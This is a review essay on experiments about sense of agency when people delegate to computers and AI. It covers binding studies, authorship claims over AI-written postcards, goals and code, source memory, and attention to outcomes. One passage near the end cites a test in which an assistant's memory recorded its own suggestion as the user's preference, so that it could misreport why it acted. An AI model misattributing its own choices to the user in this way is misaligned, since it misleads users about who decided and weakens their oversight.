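Steering and supervising only loosely resemble delegation, in which one party says what they want and another does it. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) studied this arrangement between people in two experiments with pairs of participants. The "leader" pressed a key when they chose, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The tone was the signal for the "follower" to press a key as well. In the second experiment, the follower's key also produced a tone. Both people estimated the intervals between these events, and the researchers counted it as binding if the leader's estimates were shorter than the follower's.

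Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval before their own tone and for the interval between that tone and the follower's key press. Their estimates did not differ for the last interval, between the follower's key press and the follower's tone. Leaders thus appeared to feel agency over getting the follower to act, but not over what that action produced. Comparing leaders with followers can't show whether both felt agency over the final tone or neither did, though Pfister and colleagues favour the view that neither did.

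They offer several explanations for the missing effect: leaders knew that the follower had caused the final tone, the tone came later than the other events, and two of those events came in between. The positive findings are also fairly fragile, since they come from 28 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second, and some differences only just reached significance on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass. Leaders, unlike followers, could also choose when to act, so the shorter estimates may partly reflect that freedom.

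The leader in these experiments decided only when to start, but Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, gave the person in charge a decision with consequences. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, subordinate and victim. The subordinate pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned five euro cents, and the other did neither. Both keys produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. In one condition the subordinate chose the key while the commander looked on, and in the other the commander chose and the subordinate had to obey.

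Subordinates estimated the interval between the key press and the tone at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed, which suggests that obeying weakened their sense of agency. The researchers wondered whether commanders would gain the agency that subordinates lost. Commanders estimated the interval at 477 milliseconds when they ordered a shock and 475 when they watched the subordinate decide. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between these two conditions, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find one.

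The commanders, however, rated their own responsibility at 81.5% on average when they gave orders, which was not significantly less than the 89% they reported when they chose and pressed the key themselves. They rated it at 41% when they obeyed orders.

In the first experiment the commander spoke while the subordinate pressed a key, so the lack of binding might have been because the commander made no hand movement. In a second experiment, commanders pressed a key that displayed the order on the subordinate's screen, then estimated the time between their own key press and the tone. The subordinate had to obey the order in one condition, saw a random order substituted by a computer in another, and could ignore the order in a third. The commanders understood how much influence they had, rating their responsibility at 90%, 64% and 42% respectively, but their time estimates did not differ significantly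 between the conditions.

Caspar and colleagues caution that commanders may report responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. That is a fair objection to treating the ratings as reports of inner experience, but it matters less if the ratings are used to predict what people will say when asked who was responsible.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants ordered shocks that either a person or a simple robot delivered. The researchers expected a stronger sense of agency with the robot, because people cannot share responsibility with a device as easily as with a person, but they found no difference in binding. It also did not matter whether participants decided for themselves or passed on an order from the experimenter. Because no participant delivered a shock directly, the experiment cannot show whether the sense of agency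 was equally weak or equally intact in every condition. The robot also made no decisions and only pressed whichever button the participant had selected.

### Giving instructions to a computer

Didion and colleagues come closest to studying delegation to software. They adapted the leader and follower experiment by putting a computer in the follower's place. They ran both studies online, with participants working alone on their own computers.

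In each trial of the first study, which provided usable data from 35 people, the participant pressed a key, a beep sounded, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. The voice stood for the computer's action because the researchers thought it unrealistic to have a computer press a button without a robot. For a general instruction, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. For a specific instruction, they pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated that direction.

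Each of the three intervals between these events lasted between 200 and 700 milliseconds. Participants knew in advance which interval they would estimate, and chose an answer between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. They judged the interval between their key press and the beep to be shorter than it was, the usual sign of binding. Their estimates for the interval between the beep and the voice showed no significant shift. They judged the last interval, between the voice and the movement of the square, to be longer than it was. It made no difference whether the instruction was general or specific.

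The researchers saw two problems with this set-up. The computer responded to the beep rather than directly to the participant, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second study, which had usable data from 47 people, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game. A ghost moved left or right, and participants won ten points if it went one way and lost ten if it went the other. With a specific instruction, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. With a general one, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. The voice now responded directly to the key press after 300 to 700 milliseconds, and the ghost moved 200 to 600 milliseconds later.

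Binding appeared for the computer's response, as participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement by about 31 milliseconds, but this was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). The kind of instruction again made no difference to either estimate. Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt agency over the computer's response, but not over the final outcome.

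This conclusion goes a little beyond the data. A non-significant result does not prove that binding was absent, and zero has an unusual meaning in this analysis. People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones regardless of their sense of agency, so the researchers first removed the part of each error predicted by the interval's length. In a standard analysis of this kind, the remaining errors average about zero across all the data, so if one interval averages below zero, the other must average above it. The firm result is therefore the difference of roughly 73 milliseconds between the two intervals. Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern in the first study, but do not say whether this was true of the second.

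The two intervals also differed in ways unrelated to agency. One ran from a key press to a spoken word and the other from a spoken word to a silent movement, and people may perceive these intervals differently. Neither study included a condition in which the voice spoke and the ghost moved without any instruction, which would have helped to settle this.

The second study also measured the judgement of agency. At intervals during the game, participants rated how much they had caused the ghost to move in the last round, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They mostly said they had caused it after specific instructions that won points, but mostly said they had not after general instructions, whether they won or lost.

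Participants who had pressed the space bar were right that they had not chosen the direction. But the ghost would not have moved without the key press, so in the literal sense of the question they had caused it to move every time. They seem to have understood the question as being about who decided, and they largely disowned the result because the computer had picked the direction. Like pressing the space bar, the instruction "sort out the supplier problem" starts an action without determining what will happen.

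The comparison does not show how people judge a specific instruction that turns out badly. Participants picked the direction that won points in over 99% of the trials where they had a choice, and the researchers discarded the rare exceptions. A good outcome was clearly not enough to make people feel responsible for the movement, because those who won points after a general instruction still denied having caused it. But nobody knows whether people who gave a specific instruction and lost would still have claimed the ghost's movement as their own. This case matters a great deal with real agents. If the owner had written "offer them the refund if they keep complaining" and regretted it a week later, they would have a strong motive to blame the agent, but the experiment does not show whether they would.

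Didion and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple and that they cannot show that the findings apply to personal agents. The computer in their studies was a scripted voice that either repeated the instruction or picked a direction at random. It did not interpret or plan, and everything it did was over in less than two seconds.

### Working beside a machine, or just watching it

Users also act themselves while an agent stands ready to act for them. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, studied this situation with a circle that grew on the screen until someone stopped it. The longer participants waited before stopping it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if nobody had stopped it by the time it turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the researchers described as an artificial partner.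 Bobby was a script set to step in on 30% of the trials, and only when the circle was large.

After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, followed by a change of colour, and participants also held down a key to reproduce the interval between the two. The researchers compared only rounds in which the participant, not Bobby, had stopped the circle. In the first experiment, with 123 people, average ratings of control fell from 69 when participants acted alone to 63 with Bobby, but the reproduced interval shrank from 98% of its true length to 91%, which indicates stronger binding. In a second experiment, with 102 people, ratings fell from 72 to 62 and the reproduced interval shrank from 89% to 84%.

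The second experiment also had rounds in which Bobby only watched. Participants then felt about as much in control as they did alone, so the drop in their ratings came from Bobby's ability to act. The researchers also attribute the increase in binding to this ability, but the evidence for that is weaker. The reproduced interval was 87% when Bobby watched, which did not differ reliably from the interval when participants played alone or with an active Bobby. Even the increase itself is uncertain. Pooled over both experiments, the data were only about three times as likely if the increase was real as if it was not, which just meets the usual threshold for evidence.

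Le and colleagues suggest that binding grew stronger because Bobby's presence gave participants a real choice. They could have left the action to him, whereas alone they had to act. The researchers also suggest that ratings fell because having to think about what Bobby might do made the decision harder and left participants feeling that control was shared. Whatever the mechanism, people gave themselves less credit for something they had done entirely by themselves, which is a small case of disowning one's own work rather than the machine's. The ratings should not be taken too literally, because participants in the first experiment still rated their control at 32 out of 100 in rounds where they did nothing and watched the circle stop by itself.

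At the other extreme, people only watch a machine act. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) built a "ghost button" that sank by itself on a computer's command. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and participants used a clock to report when they had heard it. They showed binding, much as another group did in a companion experiment when pressing a button themselves. In earlier work by members of the same team, people showed no binding when a robot triggered a tone by sending a Bluetooth command, but they did when the same kind of robot triggered it with a visible movement. The researchers conclude that seeing the button go down is enough to give people a vicarious sense of agency, a feeling of authorship over what someone or something else does.

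If the researchers are right, AI agents should rarely produce this feeling, since they work through software commands that nobody sees. But predictable timing is a simpler explanation for the result, because it can produce binding without any sense of agency. The tone always came exactly 250 milliseconds after the button sank, whereas the tones in the comparison condition came without warning. The researchers varied the tone's pitch to check whether participants had merely learned which sound to expect, but they never varied its timing. They also did not ask participants how much control they felt over the ghost button's tones, because the question would have been strange. If participants would have found it strange, they probably did not believe they controlled the tones.

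### When feeling and judgement disagree

Four of these experiments used both kinds of measure, and between them they produced four different combinations:

| Experiment | What changed | Binding | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | The computer took over more steps | Weaker | Lower (causing the manoeuvre) |
| Caspar and colleagues, first experiment | Participants ordered a shock instead of choosing and giving it themselves | Weaker | About the same (responsibility) |
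| Didion and colleagues, second study | The instruction was specific instead of general | No difference | Higher (causing the movement) |
| Le and colleagues | An artificial partner could step in | Slightly stronger | Lower (control) |

Most of these researchers explain such disagreements by saying that feeling and judgement come from separate processes, so commanders can know they are responsible for a shock without having the feeling that usually comes with causing one.

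Another possibility is that binding never measured a feeling of agency, which would remove some of the disagreement. The link that Woolford and Suzuki found between binding and reported intention in pairs of people did not appear when the partner was a computer, which gives this idea some support. The ratings also don't all measure the same thing. A person can reasonably deny having caused an outcome and still accept responsibility for it, so a drop in one rating is weak evidence about the others.

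The ratings are still the more useful evidence about delegation. In them, people tend to claim an outcome to the extent that they decided what it would be. Commanders felt less responsible when a computer scrambled their orders, and the ghost's players claimed its movement when they had chosen the direction. People also seem to rely on what they know about who did what. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a computer. Participants did not show the binding seen with a human partner, but they reported causing the outcome when the experimenters told them they had.

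That last finding matters for agents that act under the user's identity. If people judge their own part by what they are told, a sent folder that shows every message under the user's name misinforms them. However, Obhi and Hall's participants heard directly from an experimenter, and an email header is a much weaker statement.

### From split seconds to hours of work

None of these experiments reproduces the situation of a user whose agent works for three hours, and the most obvious difference is the delay. Caspar and colleagues (2022) cite earlier evidence that changes in the sense of agency no longer measurably alter people's perception of time once an effect comes more than four seconds after the action. Since time perception is the main tool for detecting the sense of agency, these studies don't show that users lack it when an agent's results arrive hours later.

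The feeling of agency may fade after two or three events in a row, as Pfister and colleagues suggest, so it may be long gone after an agent has read forty emails, checked an invoice and drafted three replies. But people care about real outcomes in a way that they do not care about tones. An owner who has worried about the supplier all week may feel strongly involved in how the dispute ends, whatever happened in between. An experiment with a ten-point prize for a ghost provides very little evidence about this.

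The machines in these experiments also had almost no discretion. They repeated an instruction, corrected an error, picked at random or followed a fixed script. Participants could understand the setup after a few practice rounds, so they could easily say which part had been theirs. An agent's user often can't, because the agent may have followed the instruction closely, filled a gap in it sensibly or misread it, and all three can look the same from the outside. The finding that people claim as their own what they specified is therefore hard to apply to a request that specifies only part of the task.

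In nearly all of these experiments, participants could see which part the machine had played, a feature that has received less attention. The voice that answered them was clearly synthetic, and after every round with Bobby an on-screen message showed who had acted. The exception was the joystick task, in which Ueda and colleagues kept the computer's help secret. Participants there continued to feel in control until the computer was removing more than nine-tenths of their error, though they were also steering the whole time, so secrecy alone can't explain the result. An agent that sends email from its user's address also hides its part, so the reduced sense of agency found in most of the laboratory studies, where the machine's work was usually identified as such, may not apply to that user.

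## Claiming, disowning and misremembering work made with AI

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged an event within seconds of causing it. With real work, people often judge authorship later, when they sign a document, answer a colleague who asks who wrote it, or find it again after a month. A person may feel that a text isn't theirs, put their name on it anyway, and eventually remember having written it. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly in people who used AI to produce text or code, and have found that one reaction predicts the others poorly.

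### Signing what the machine wrote

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two early experiments on this. In one, run in July 2022, 30 people each created four postcards to a friend, as if visiting New York, and posted them on a blog-style website. They wrote one postcard unaided. The language model GPT-3 supplied the text for the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, picked from three versions of another, and took the remaining one as given. When they posted each postcard, they typed the author's name into an empty box. They also marked on a line between "me" and "AI" whom each text should belong to.

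In private, participants mostly placed the AI's postcards towards the "AI" end of the line. Yet when they credited the text publicly, only six or seven of the 30, depending on the method, mentioned the AI as an author, and nearly all the others gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

Participants were unlikely to be confused about where the text came from, since they had just received it from the AI. Their comments suggest that they thought signing it was acceptable. Seventeen of the 30 said that labelling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory, some because they saw the AI as a tool and some because the recipient might be offended that the sender had not bothered to write. A weakness of the ownership question is that it asks to whom a text *should* belong, which people can answer based on what they think is fair, regardless of whether they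 feel the text is theirs.

Half of the participants received texts from a model fine-tuned on samples of the participants' own writing. The others received generic texts but believed that these were personalised too. The personalised texts were measurably closer to the participants' style, but this made no detectable difference to their sense of ownership or to whether they credited the AI. With only 15 people in each group, the data favoured "no difference" in ownership by little more than two to one. An agent that has read years of someone's email might imitate them well enough to change the result.

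People felt more in control of the postcard's content when they could change up to thirty words of the AI's text than when they chose a version or accepted the one they were given. Their ownership ratings did not differ significantly between these three methods, but people who felt more in control tended to claim more ownership, whichever method they used.

In the second experiment, 96 people each received two postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. Participants claimed slightly more ownership when they believed the writer was an AI. They credited Sasha in 79 cases and the AI in 71. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to credit an AI than a person, but a gap of eight people is too small to yield the very large test statistic they report, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

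The form that participants filled in may have mattered more. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 74% credited it. In the first experiment, they had to mention the AI unprompted, and 23% of those who used its text unchanged did so. The gap is large, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two forms and other details differed. How strongly people felt the text was theirs was only weakly related to whether they credited the AI. The name someone puts on a text is therefore poor evidence of where they believe it came from.

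### Remembering whose idea it was

The postcard senders knew whose words they were signing. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this people still remember after a week.

Source memory is the ability to remember where something came from, as opposed to the thing itself. According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of this ability, people work out the source of a memory from its details, such as how a text looked, where they were, what they felt, or the effort of thinking it up. When these details are missing or much the same for both sources, people rely on how familiar the material seems or how easily it reads. Zindulka and colleagues cite an older experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from the experimenter. The participants later attributed much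 of the material to the wrong source. Working with a chatbot creates similar conditions, because the user's words and the chatbot's appear in the same document and font.

The 184 participants, all from the US or the UK, worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem they entered five ideas of one to three words. They thought of half the ideas themselves and copied the other half from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. Then they added a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. The idea and the sentence could each come from the participant or the chatbot, which produced four combinations.

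About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They did not see the ideas again. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory of the earlier work.

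Participants recognised their own work well, though less so if the chatbot had been involved. The estimated rate fell from 97.6% when they had done everything themselves to 87.9% when the AI had supplied both parts. Their memory of the source was much less reliable:

| Who supplied the idea | Who supplied the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
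| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so 37.7% means people were systematically wrong. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. When the idea was theirs and the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea 36% of the time.

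These figures mean that people said "that was my idea" for 92% of the ideas when they had both had the idea and written the sentence, 64% when they had only had the idea, 62% when they had only written the sentence, and 21% when they had done neither. On average, having had the idea raised the chance of claiming it by about 37 percentage points, and having written the sentence raised it by about 35. Who wrote the sentence therefore influenced people's answers about the idea almost as much as who had the idea.

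This casts some doubt on Zindulka and colleagues' recommendation that people do a whole task either alone or with AI to remember sources better. Someone who remembered nothing about an idea and assumed it came from whoever wrote the sentence would score well in the consistent workflows and badly in the mixed ones, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Consistency may therefore raise scores by making that assumption correct more often, without improving memory.

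Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimate that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise people guessed, crediting themselves in 57% of guesses about ideas and the AI in 60% of guesses about sentences, so they tended to overclaim ideas and disown wording. The researchers suggest that a half-remembered idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent finished sentence feels like something from a chatbot.

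These mild leanings alone cannot explain the worst result. If people had guessed at the same rates in every workflow, they would have correctly identified the chatbot's ideas about 65% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.65). They did so only 37.7% of the time, probably because having written the sentence themselves misled them about whose idea it was.

People also had little idea when they were wrong. Their confidence in that worst case averaged 80 out of 100 and was hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An honest and confident "that was my idea" is therefore very weak evidence of who had the idea when the person developed it but may not have come up with it.

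Some of the loss may happen during the work itself. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 59 computing students three short programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55. The ChatGPT group wrote better code but answered 41% of an immediate quiz about the tasks correctly, compared with 53% in the other group. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with but did not forget any faster. The quiz did not test whether students remembered who had done the work, but someone who remembers little about a task has few details from which to work that out.

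### Owning the idea but not the execution

Psychologists trace the feeling that something is yours, called psychological ownership, to controlling it, knowing it well and putting something of yourself into it. Letting an AI do the work tends to reduce all three. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having an AI write people's personal goals. In the study, 470 US adults wrote a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

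Independent raters judged the AI's goals to be more specific, measurable and realistic than the goals people wrote themselves. But people who received the AI's goals rated their ownership at 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.22 among those who wrote their own, and were less committed to them. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own authorship at 36 even though they had written none of the text, perhaps because they were taking credit for the reflection.

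Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned. Those with AI-written goals remembered them less accurately, even though these goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember them by. In this group, 46.6% said they had acted on at least two of their three goals, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own.

Chi and colleagues estimate that lower ownership accounts for about a third of this difference in action. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from almost nothing to twice the reported effect. The researchers also did not vary ownership independently. The AI chose the goals as well as their wording, and people who received its goals agreed less that these reflected what they truly wanted. They may have felt less ownership, and done less, because the goals did not suit them.

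The result still matters for delegation when an agent's action commits the user to do something afterwards. For example, an agent may promise a supplier that the user will call on Friday. If promises resemble goals in this respect, which nobody has tested, the user may be less likely to call than if they had made the promise themselves.

People can feel that work is theirs even when AI produced it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task they had done with AI that felt like theirs and one that didn't. When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like theirs and 63% for the one that didn't. Two respondents who had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw felt strongly that the books they made with AI were theirs. The disowned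 tasks were more often chores that people could have done but preferred to hand over, such as routine emails and formatting.

The respondents mostly attributed the difference to who had led the process. They felt that work was theirs if they had directed it, rewritten it or rejected poor versions, and disowned work that they had only approved. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one of them wrote. They also disowned things they did not understand. Their willingness to tell others about the AI depended instead on what colleagues or clients would think, and some people who were proud of the work still kept quiet about the AI.

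These are useful hypotheses rather than measurements. Only 64 people described at least one task, the researchers recruited through their own networks, and most respondents used AI heavily. Respondents also chose the tasks themselves and may have chosen ones that fitted their ideas about what ownership should depend on.

Programmers who work with agents divide the credit in a similar way. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports that team members tied ownership to having the idea and guiding the work, not to carrying it out. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application with coding agents. The course required students to state in each commit, or saved set of changes, which agent had produced it and whether they had edited the code by hand. The researchers could therefore compare the students' own accounts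 with a record.

The 33 students who answered a survey credited themselves with a median of 50% of the ideas but only 20% of the code. Half of them had read 30% or less of the code the agent generated. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, yet 52% said they would put the project in their portfolio, so some apparently showed the ghostwriter effect with software. About half felt responsible for defects. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) describes a similar split in a 30-person experiment from *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026). As the AI contributed more, participants felt less ownership of the code, but their willingness to answer for it changed comparatively little.

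Among the 15 students whose commits stated where the code came from, those who claimed more of the code as their own had not declared more work by hand at the time. Eleven had never declared any, yet they claimed a median of 20% of the code. This looks like overclaiming, but the comparison is rough because the sample is very small, some students may have forgotten to declare small edits, and a share of the code is not the same as a share of commits. Some were probably also counting their ideas. One student claimed 55% of the code, explaining that its structure existed before the agent began.

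The students' claim to the ideas is also hard to verify. They were supposed to set out their ideas in written specifications before the agent started coding, but agents committed 69% of these. One student, who had not read any of the code, claimed none of it but 70% of the ideas, though the team's specifications had all come from the agent. The agent may have been writing down what the student had told it. But people in the memory experiment often claimed a chatbot's ideas after adding only a sentence, so students who had directed an agent for days could easily do the same. Pinto and colleagues did not test whether they did.

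In 14 pairs, both partners answered the survey and one had made more commits. That partner usually felt more ownership of the code but did not report knowing it any better. Running the agent apparently made people feel the code was theirs without teaching them much about it.

### Actions the user never saw

In nearly all of these studies, people read the work before it was sent or used, or could have. An agent that acts alone in someone's mailbox may not give them that chance. No published study seems to have tested whether people remember which actions an agent took in their own account. Zindulka and colleagues note that the human always made the final decision in their experiment, and they expect memory to be worse when the AI decides by itself.

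They may be right, but much depends on how the user divides the work. If the agent always handles the supplier's emails, the business owner can correctly infer that it wrote the one about the refund, even with no memory of it. That inference fails when the owner and the agent each write some of the emails, an arrangement that resembles the mixed workflows in which people made most of their mistakes.

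An owner who never saw the refund email has no memory of it to misattribute. When they find it months later, they are more like the participants who faced a sentence that was new to them. These participants said they had worked on 18% of the new sentences about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on the week before, even though each new sentence about a familiar problem contained a distinctive name that should have made it easier to reject. The owner knows the dispute with the supplier very well, so an unseen email about it could also seem familiar.

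That would be an extreme form of overclaiming, because the owner would remember an event that never happened to them. But the experiment probably exaggerates the risk for a message like this one. Two-thirds of the sentences were the participants' own work, which encouraged them to say yes, and their answers had no consequences. A concession the owner would have refused is also more surprising than a sentence about plastic waste.

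If people's guesses lean the same way here as in the experiment, an owner who has forgotten the details would credit the agent with the wording and themselves with the decision to refund. Since the agent's real error was the decision, the owner would mistake that error for their own. But the owner may claim the wording as well, because the email carries their name and perhaps imitates their style, neither of which was true of the sentences in the experiment.

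The ghostwriter effect doesn't apply as directly to agents, because it depends on people choosing whom to name as the author. People creating postcards made that choice when they filled in the author box, but users don't make it when an agent sends messages from their address.

The findings on psychological ownership seem more likely to carry over, and they suggest that users will disown the work. A user who wrote a five-word instruction and never saw the resulting email did not control it, does not know what it says and put almost nothing into it. Soon afterwards, they will probably feel that the email was not theirs. The programmers and illustrators could claim the idea, but a user who gave such a vague instruction can hardly do so. The same user might still claim the email six months later, as cue integration predicts, but these studies do not show whether people change in this way.

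Unlike the participants in the memory experiment, real users can also look things up, but that helps only if they suspect there is something to check and the record is right. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user, instead of accepting it, asked when their passport would expire. The assistant's memory system still stored the suggestion as the user's preference. If something similar happened in the mailbox and the owner asked the agent why it had agreed to the refund, the agent might wrongly answer that the owner preferred to settle such disputes quickly. The owner might no longer remember well enough to object.

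## Whether blurred authorship makes people miss errors

An owner who no longer knows whether they agreed to the refund may also be less likely to notice that it was a mistake, for either of two opposite reasons. They may think of the supplier as the agent's business and pay little attention to how the dispute turns out. Or they may take the agent's email for their own and read it less critically, as people often do with their own work. The refund goes unquestioned either way, so you can't tell from the number of missed errors which of the two happened. The difference matters because reminding people that the agent wrote the email should help those who take it for their own, but could make those who see the work as the agent's even less attentive.

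Psychologists have found some evidence for both effects, though not with AI agents. Other researchers have counted the errors programmers miss in an agent's code, but haven't measured whether the programmers felt the code was their own work or the agent's.

### Paying less attention to results

People tend to do less when somebody else could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) asked whether this is only an excuse people make afterwards or whether it changes how they process the results of their actions. They recorded participants' electrical brain activity while they took voluntary actions with more or less unpleasant outcomes. Participants reported less agency over the outcomes in rounds where another player could have acted in their place, even though it was always obvious who had caused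 them.

Their brains also responded less to the outcomes. This response, the feedback-related negativity, is a brief dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a person sees the result of an action. It is usually larger after bad results than good ones, and researchers commonly treat it as a sign that the brain is checking whether the result was worse than expected. Beyer and colleagues took the smaller dip to mean that participants were monitoring the outcomes less.

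Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, repeated the experiment with 20 people in a brain scanner. Participants believed they were playing with someone they had met before the session, but the other player was a computer program. A balloon swelled on the screen, and the participant could press a button to stop it before it burst. Participants lost 1 to 30 points for stopping it, usually fewer the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 if it burst. They lost nothing if the other player stopped it.

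The researchers analysed only the rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon. The presence of the other player lowered ratings of control by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 8, which confirmed the earlier finding. The scans only partly supported the idea that people monitor outcomes less when another player is present. Visual areas at the back of the brain responded more strongly to outcomes when people played alone, as they would if people were paying closer attention. But the researchers did not find the difference they had predicted in the prefrontal areas.

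Beyer and colleagues, like Le and colleagues after them, attribute the reduced feeling of control to the extra difficulty of deciding while guessing what someone else will do. The precuneus, a brain area that is active when people think about others' intentions, was more active when the other player was present and when people felt less in control. However, a statistical test did not support the idea that this activity explained the other player's effect on the ratings.

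A machine can also lower people's ratings of control if they see it as capable of acting. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues had 30 people play the balloon game with Cozmo, a small robot that could tap a cube to stop the balloon. Participants felt less in control of the outcomes of their own actions when Cozmo could have stepped in than when it was inactive. A passive air pump that could affect the game in the same way did not lower the ratings. In a third experiment, the robot lowered ratings about as much as a human partner did. Le and colleagues later found a similar drop with their on-screen partner, Bobby. These ratings do not show whether people also pay less attention to outcomes when the partner is a machine.

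*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) reports further evidence of weaker outcome processing. Forty people chose between gambles alone, with one partner or in a group of five, or had to accept someone else's choice. The less responsibility the arrangement gave them, the less responsible they felt and the more weakly their brains responded to the outcome about 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Unlike the balloon players, these participants did have less influence in some conditions. A weaker response may have been reasonable, since the result of a group vote is weaker evidence about one's own choice than the result of a private bet.

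These brain responses do not show that participants missed errors. In the 2018 balloon game, the number of points lost stayed on the screen for two seconds, and nobody tested whether participants overlooked it. They also did not play reliably worse with the other player present, losing about as many points on the balloons they stopped themselves as they did without that player. In El Zein and colleagues' experiment, every gamble had the same chance of success, so participants had nothing to learn from the outcomes, and ignoring them could not have led to worse choices.

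The balloon experiments also concern how people monitor the results of their own actions, whereas an agent's user has to monitor what the agent did. The results therefore apply most directly to an owner who still answers some of the supplier's emails while the agent stands ready to take over. That owner may pay a little less attention to the consequences of their own replies, but the experiments don't show whether they would also overlook the agent's replies. People's brains do register mistakes made by others. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* cites studies in which people's brain responses differed depending on whether a robotic arm they were watching acted correctly.

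### Going easy on one's own work

People who overclaim authorship of an agent's work could miss its errors even when they are paying attention, because people are often uncritical of their own reasoning. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this tendency in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if someone else had made them.

The trick relied on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for a different one. In an example from New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), people pick the more attractive of two photographs and often do not notice when the experimenter then shows them the other one. Trouche and colleagues describe a survey on moral questions in which experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers. Many respondents missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite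 of their original answers. Researchers have found similar effects with political opinions, financial decisions, and the taste of jam.

In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, along with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

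Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%). In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rates were nearly the same: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing an argument therefore hardly helped them find their mistakes, but some of them rejected the same argument minutes later when they thought it was a stranger's.

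Participants who rejected their own argument kept the answer that the researchers had falsely attributed to them, which is a direct example of overclaiming. In the first experiment, 44 of the people who missed the switch had originally been right, and 18 of them kept a wrong answer they had never given and rejected their own correct argument. In the second experiment, 16 out of 37 did the same. An owner who defended the agent's refund as their own decision would be making a similar mistake. But the owner has more at stake than participants who were paid 70 cents to solve logic problems, and would probably be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

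Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* is more sceptical. People who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, and the main analysis left them out. The remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. This is a fair point about how common the effect is, but inattention alone does not easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

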